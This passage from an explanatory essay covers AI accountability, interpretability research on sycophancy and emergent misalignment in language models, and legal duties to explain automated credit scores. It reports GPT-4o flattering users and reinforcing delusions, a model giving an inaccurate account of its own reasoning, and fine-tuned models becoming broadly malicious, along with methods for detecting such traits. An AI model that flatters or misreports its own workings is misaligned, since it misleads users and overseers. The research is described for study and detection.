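| Moral accountability | People able to explain their actions to others | Partial. OpenAI explained its decision clearly, but the cause of the flattery only tentatively |
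| Public accountability | Public officials who answer to a forum that can question and judge them | Would arise if, say, a welfare office relied on the model |
| Active responsibility | People who know they have a duty to prevent harm and are able to carry it out | Large. No release test covered sycophancy, and testers' doubts could not stop the launch |

Blame is the easiest of these to assign, although it is the one Matthias worried about. The worst gap was in active responsibility, before anything had gone wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose a condition called tracing, which requires at least one person in the chain to understand the system's abilities and limits and to accept having to answer for it. At OpenAI, the testers had some of the relevant knowledge, but other people had the power to decide. Letting a tester's judgement block a launch gives some of that power to people with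 the knowledge.

Even with good procedures, some gaps in responsibility will remain, because a developer may run every reasonable test and still release something harmful. Nyholm and Lang suggest that people involved with opaque medical AI should voluntarily take some responsibility for outcomes they aren't strictly to blame for. A patient could then get an apology and a remedy without anyone having to prove fault. The weakness is that the people who volunteer also decide how much responsibility they take.

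### The states' allegations

On 14 October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states filed separately but coordinated their suits and share the same lawyers. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it and use it more, and that the chatbot reinforces delusions and gives dangerous medical advice. In its complaint, Arizona calls ChatGPT "uniquely sycophantic", according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. California sued in November, calling OpenAI a public nuisance, as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports.

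No court has yet upheld these allegations, and they concern much more than one update. OpenAI says it has added parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users.

The states and OpenAI disagree about whether the agreeableness was an accident. OpenAI describes the April episode as an unintended result of changes that each looked sensible. If the states could prove that the company wanted an agreeable chatbot because it kept people talking, there would be no responsibility gap, since OpenAI would have acted on purpose. But they may not need to prove this, because part of their case is that OpenAI misled consumers about safety, which a company can do whether or not it understands its own model.

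OpenAI's openness has also given its opponents material. Florida sued in June and quoted the company's April 2025 statement in its complaint, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. Other companies may conclude that it is safer to publish less, but states can still demand records. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) describes a subpoena, also from June, in which states ask for details about sycophancy. Unlike a reader of a company blog, an investigator with a subpoena can follow up on a vague answer.

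Some of the October suits also ask courts to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless the company can show the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A judge who granted this request would have to decide what evidence would show alignment.

### What the people in charge say

The heads of AI companies don't claim to understand their models. In April 2025, the month of the GPT-4o update, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and that they are right to be. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at a United Nations conference in Geneva in May 2024 that the company had not solved interpretability.

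Amodei and Altman drew different conclusions. Amodei wants something like a brain scan for models, which would check their internals for dangerous tendencies before release, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems this way by 2027. Altman pointed out that we don't understand other people's brains neuron by neuron either, yet we can see that people follow rules and can ask them to explain themselves. The comparison is shaky on explanations, given that Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried a 1 when it hadn't. His point about observing behaviour is more persuasive, because we do mostly trust people on their record.

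Medicine offers a better argument for relying on behaviour. The philosopher Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Doctors relied on evidence that the drugs helped. If regulators had insisted on knowing the mechanism first, patients would have gone without useful treatments.

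But a drug trial can detect only the effects that researchers measure. OpenAI's A/B test resembled a trial in which researchers asked patients whether they liked the pill but never checked their blood pressure. Drugs also stay the same after approval, while OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each in effect a new drug. And a pill has roughly the same few effects in everyone, whereas people use a chatbot for anything from editing spreadsheets to discussing thoughts of suicide, so any set of test questions covers a tiny part of its use.

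Requiring a full inspection isn't realistic either. Even the method that traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku falls short on most prompts, so a rule that developers must understand a model before releasing it would currently ban every model. The practical question is whether partial inspection would catch problems that good behavioural tests miss.

### A direction for flattery

Sycophancy is a good trait to ask this about because researchers have since found a way to measure it inside a model. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues found a direction for sycophancy using the same kind of subtraction that Lindsey used to find a pattern for "all capitals". For each of two small open models, they compared the activations when the model was told to be sycophantic with those when it was told not to be. Adding the direction to a model's activations made it more sycophantic, and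 subtracting it made it less so. They did the same for malice and for making things up.

They then trained the models further on various data sets and measured how far the average activations had moved along each direction. The size of the shift correlated strongly (0.76 to 0.97) with how much of the trait the model later showed. They could also use the directions to estimate, before training, which examples would push the model towards a trait. This identified some examples that another language model had failed to filter out.

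OpenAI could in principle have compared the old and new versions of GPT-4o in this way. A large shift towards sycophancy would have given the uneasy testers a measurement to support their concern. But someone would first have had to think of measuring sycophancy, and anyone who had could have written a few hundred test questions instead. The test was missing more because of inattention than because of a lack of technique. The direction is also defined by behaviour, since the researchers found it by making models flatter people, so it is closer to a measure of sycophancy than to an explanation of it.

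Inspection has a clearer advantage when nobody knows what to look for. OpenAI's researchers inspected GPT-4o itself in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which appeared about seven weeks after the rollback. When they trained the model to give wrong answers in narrow areas, it became malicious much more widely. To see why, they used a sparse autoencoder to find which features had become more active after the training. The feature that stood out responded to morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and turning it up or down made the model more or less malicious.

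This kind of comparison doesn't require naming the trait in advance. Running it on the April update might have put a feature for gushing praise near the top of the list, where a tester who had felt that something was off might have recognised it. This is only a guess, because the researchers compared models they already knew to be very different, while a normal update changes many features at once, most of them harmlessly, and somebody has to read through the list.

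Traits can also shift during a conversation, which a comparison before release may miss. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a direction in three open models that measures how far a model has moved from its usual role as a helpful assistant. Emotional conversations tended to move the models away from that role, while coding tasks kept them in it. Limiting this movement reduced harmful replies. In 2025, OpenAI was surprised by how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and this measurement would be most useful in those conversations.

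## A refused phone contract: the duty to explain a learned score

OpenAI chose to explain publicly why ChatGPT had flattered people. Companies that score people automatically may have to explain the scores, because European law gives people a right to ask. The leading case began with a refused phone contract worth €10 a month.

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a phone contract because of her credit standing. The operator had relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells such assessments, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The refusal was puzzling because her credit score was good, as the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out.

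The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them, and the customer asked for it. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had used certain socio-demographic data and given them equal weight, according to extracts from the judgment on the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch. An Austrian court decided in October 2019 that this didn't let her understand how her score was produced. But the Vienna authorities thought the company had done enough and refused to enforce the decision. She went to another court, which asked the Court of Justice what the company had to tell her.

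These accounts don't show that the score came from a neural network. Equal weights suggest something much simpler, perhaps an average someone could work out by hand. Even so, she needed to know more than the weights. If a formula averages points for age and address, for example, a customer also has to know how many points their own address gets.

Dun & Bradstreet had only supplied a score, and the phone operator had refused the contract. The Court had dealt with this kind of arrangement in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The lawyers Barbera and D'Ottavio point out in *CJEU decision on algorithmic transparency and secret protection (CJEU C-203/22)* that the same score can therefore count as a decision or not, depending on how a client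 uses it.

### What the company has to explain

On 27 February 2025 the Court ruled that a company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that people can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't follow either. A company can't use the complexity of its method as an excuse.

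The Court reasoned that the explanation is meant to help people use their right under the GDPR to contest an automated decision and give their side, which is hard to do without knowing what the decision was based on. They may also need to check whether the company had their details right. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

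Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. The Court also found that an Austrian rule generally denying people access when it would endanger a business secret was incompatible with the GDPR. But the Court set no criteria for the weighing, as Barbera and D'Ottavio note, so a customer may still see only part of the method.

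### Which kinds of opacity a court can cure

In *How the machine thinks*, Jenna Burrell distinguishes three forms of opacity in systems that classify people. A company may keep the system secret, people may lack the technical training to read it, or it may be a learned model whose workings and scale keep even trained readers from understanding it.

The ruling can partly reduce secrecy, since an official will see the method even if the customer doesn't. It helps most with the lack of training, because the company now has to explain its method in plain language. It can't help in the same way with scale, because a judge who received all the weights of a large network would be no better able to understand them than the researchers who have spent years studying such networks.

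A company can get round this by running its model again with different data and reporting what happens. For example, it can remove a missed payment from the customer's record and see whether the score now passes. This works for a handwritten formula or a network with billions of weights, and nobody has to know why the output changed. Asking a language model for its reasons is no substitute, given that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly described how it did addition. The customer learns something reliable about their own case from the rerun, but may learn little about the procedure. The Court accepted that this could be enough for profiling like Dun & Bradstreet's, but whether it would be enough for a large learned model is less certain.

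### One refusal, two explanations

A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have to differ for the decision to change. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss commentary, connects the Court's suggestion with work on such explanations by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell. The main alternative is to use Shapley values, from game theory, to divide the result among the customer's data.

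Suppose an applicant has missed a payment and has recently moved house. The pass mark is 50. The model gives 60 points to someone with neither problem, 55 to someone with only one, and 30 to someone with both, so it refuses this applicant.

To get the Shapley values, start with a clean record, add the problems one at a time in every possible order, and average the effect of each:

| Order | Effect of the missed payment | Effect of the move |
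|---|---|---|
| Missed payment first | 60 to 55, so -5 | 55 to 30, so -25 |
| Move first | 55 to 30, so -25 | 60 to 55, so -5 |
| Average | -15 | -15 |

With $n$ problems there are $n!$ orders, and the Shapley value of problem $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $S$ is the set of problems that come before $i$ in that order and $v$ is the score for someone with exactly those problems. The values always add up to the whole difference, here the 30 points between 60 and 30.

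The counterfactual explanation is that the applicant would have passed with 55 points without the missed payment. The same is true of the move.

Both explanations are correct, but both can mislead. An applicant who hears that each problem lowered their score by 15 points will expect to reach 45 by fixing one of them, which is still a fail, when they would actually reach 55 and pass. An applicant who hears only that they would have passed without the missed payment may think that a missed payment is enough for a refusal, when by itself it lowers the score by 5 points. The best explanation is that the combination was the reason. With two problems, a company can say in one sentence that either would have been acceptable, but not both.

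Shapley values can't convey that, because very different rules produce the same values:

| How the problems combine | Neither | One | Both | Shapley value of each | Is fixing one enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They are much worse together | 60 | 55 | 30 | -15 | Yes |
| They add up | 60 | 45 | 30 | -15 | No |
| Either does all the damage | 60 | 30 | 30 | -15 | No |

A joint effect can also be divided among features in more than one way. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) compares two methods on a German credit data set, for a change in four features that turns a refusal into an approval. Ordinary Shapley values attribute 27% of the improvement to credit history, while a version that follows the change in small steps attributes 14%.

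Counterfactuals have a different weakness in that there are usually too many of them. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a person can be combined in over a million ways, and the company picks which change to mention. It could tell our applicant about the move and omit the payment. Some changes are also beyond the applicant's control. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) contrasts becoming younger with cancelling a credit card. Still, someone who learns that they would have passed at age 50 has grounds for an age discrimination complaint, even though they can't change their age.

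### Choosing reasons in the United States

Since the Equal Credit Opportunity Act was amended in 1976, American lenders that refuse credit have had to choose the "principal reasons" and give them to the applicant. Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Act, these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, but the lender needn't say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It could therefore list the missed payment and the move without mentioning that neither alone would have led to a refusal.

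Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing which reasons to list in a refusal notice. It computes Shapley values and lists the factors with the largest ones. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The first two factors share the 4 equally, so each gets a Shapley value of 2, and a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the unlisted factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed ones. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason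 to check it.

Ranking factors by what happens when each is corrected alone doesn't always work either. If either of two problems is enough to lower the score by the full amount, as in the last row of the table, correcting only one leaves the score unchanged, and neither would count as a reason. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice has to guide the choice of method, and that the present rules leave part of that choice open.

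The duty to give reasons still applies, although the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, withdrew a circular about it in May 2025. In that circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB had told lenders that using a complex algorithm didn't excuse them from giving specific reasons. A rule published in April 2026 removed Regulation B's "effects test", a way of showing discrimination from a policy's results without proving intent. Shanklin and colleagues report that this rule left the notice requirements in place, and that neither change affected the Act or the official interpretation they rely on.

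An American applicant gets reasons without having to ask. The Austrian customer can also ask how the company used her data, but she was still in court more than five years after winning her first ruling.

### Checking an explanation against the model

A company can check a counterfactual by running the model on the changed data. An explanation that summarises how a model behaves is harder to check. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a simple model can use race to predict the scores well even if COMPAS depends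 on race only through those correlations.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects what the model does, but tests of faithfulness can give conflicting results. One test removes the factor named in the explanation and checks whether the score no longer supports the decision. Another keeps only that factor and checks whether the score still supports the decision. In the original example, the explanation "because of the missed payment" passes the first test because removing the missed payment raises the score from 30 to 55, which is high enough to avoid refusal. It fails the second because someone with only a missed payment would also score 55. If either problem alone were enough to cause the full drop in score, the results would be reversed. So a claim that an explanation has "passed a faithfulness test" means little unless the company also says which test.

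Selbæk and Hammer (2026) propose a more direct test in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They rebuild the model's predictions by adding up the effects that the explanation gives for each factor, then compare the totals with the model's output on new cases. If the four kinds of applicant in the phone example are equally common, adding the average effects gives scores of 65, 50, 50 and 35, while the model's own scores are 60, 55, 55 and 30. The rebuilt scores capture 82% of the variation in the model's scores, but each is wrong by five points, and applicants with one problem end up exactly on the pass mark.

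Selbæk and Hammer ran the test on 13 real data sets and nine artificial ones. On real data, where factors tend to be related, explanations based on Shapley values reproduced the models best. When the factors were unrelated, simple average effects did slightly better. They also damaged some explanations on purpose and found that the damaged versions scored better on two common measures of quality, which reward simplicity.

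### Using a model that people can read

Rudin advises using readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Rudin argues that if an explanation matched the model completely, nobody would need the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and that person can't tell that it is wrong.

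Rudin also denies that readable models are generally less accurate, at least when the data are meaningful facts in a table rather than pixels. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, yet three rules about age and past crimes predict arrests about as well. Long forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will have at least one error. But three rules that anyone can copy are hard to sell, so a company may have a reason to prefer a complicated model. That incentive connects Burrell's problem of scale with the problem of secrecy.

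A common objection to readable models is that they are less accurate, and there is some evidence for this in credit scoring. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods in which ensembles, which combine many simpler models, gained 0.03 to 0.05 in AUROC, the measure Goodfire used for its Alzheimer's formula. A gap of that size affects people, because a less accurate model would wrongly refuse some of them. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* reports an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever gives the best results on average, even if it is opaque.

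Rudin answers that comparisons on a fixed data set miss part of the benefit of readable models. When people can read a model, they notice errors in the data and fix them. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on fixed data, and cleaning up the data helped much more. More recently, *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) suggests that lenders can also close the gap in performance. The researchers used Shapley values from an opaque model to choose ten features, then trained readable models on those ten. The readable models performed about as well as the original. The Alzheimer's researchers similarly got a short formula from a clue in a large network.

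The accuracy argument therefore depends on the size of the gap in each case. A lender that uses this argument should have to measure the gap on its own data, by comparing its model with a readable one that someone has seriously tried to make accurate.

Some people are dissatisfied even with a readable score. SCHUFA has introduced a score from 100 to 999 points that people can recalculate themselves from twelve criteria. In a report on complaints about it, the German consumer federation vzbv (2026) describes people whose rating fell from very good to good or adequate although their finances hadn't changed. One called the drop neither transparent nor justified.

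Recalculating a score shows how many points each criterion is worth, but not why. Górski makes a similar point about explanations in general. People who want to challenge a refusal need a justification that appeals to legal and social standards, and a technical account of the model doesn't supply one. A customer who recalculates the new score correctly may also get a different number from the one that led to the refusal. SCHUFA says in *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* that only around 25% of the companies that used its old industry scores have moved to the new one.

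### Dividing the duty between developer and deployer

The EU's AI Act treats AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and divides the duties between the developer, which it calls the provider, and the company using the system, which it calls the deployer. The provider must make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, supply instructions for use (Article 13), and design the system so that people can oversee it effectively (Article 14). If a deployer's decision based on the system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (Article 86). Unlike the GDPR's rule, this also covers decisions in which a human took part.

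Naming in advance who must answer for a score makes a responsibility gap less likely, but it doesn't ensure that the company can explain the score. A bank depends on what the developer tells it, and the developer of a large network may be able to describe the training and the test results but not how the network reached a particular score.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. Górski argues that the Consumer Credit Directive therefore applies to credit decisions instead. That directive entitles consumers to an explanation of an automated credit assessment, including its logic and risks. It might not help the Austrian customer, because an ordinary monthly phone contract is probably not a credit agreement.

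Most of these duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for systems of this kind from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that the new date covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so lawyers could argue that it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

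The phone case would also test how the Act divides roles. Dun & Bradstreet built and ran its scoring system, while the operator received a score and refused the contract. If the operator only bought the score, it may not count as a deployer, and Dun & Bradstreet could argue that it didn't make the decision. Under the GDPR, the SCHUFA ruling lets the customer turn directly to the company that produced the score.
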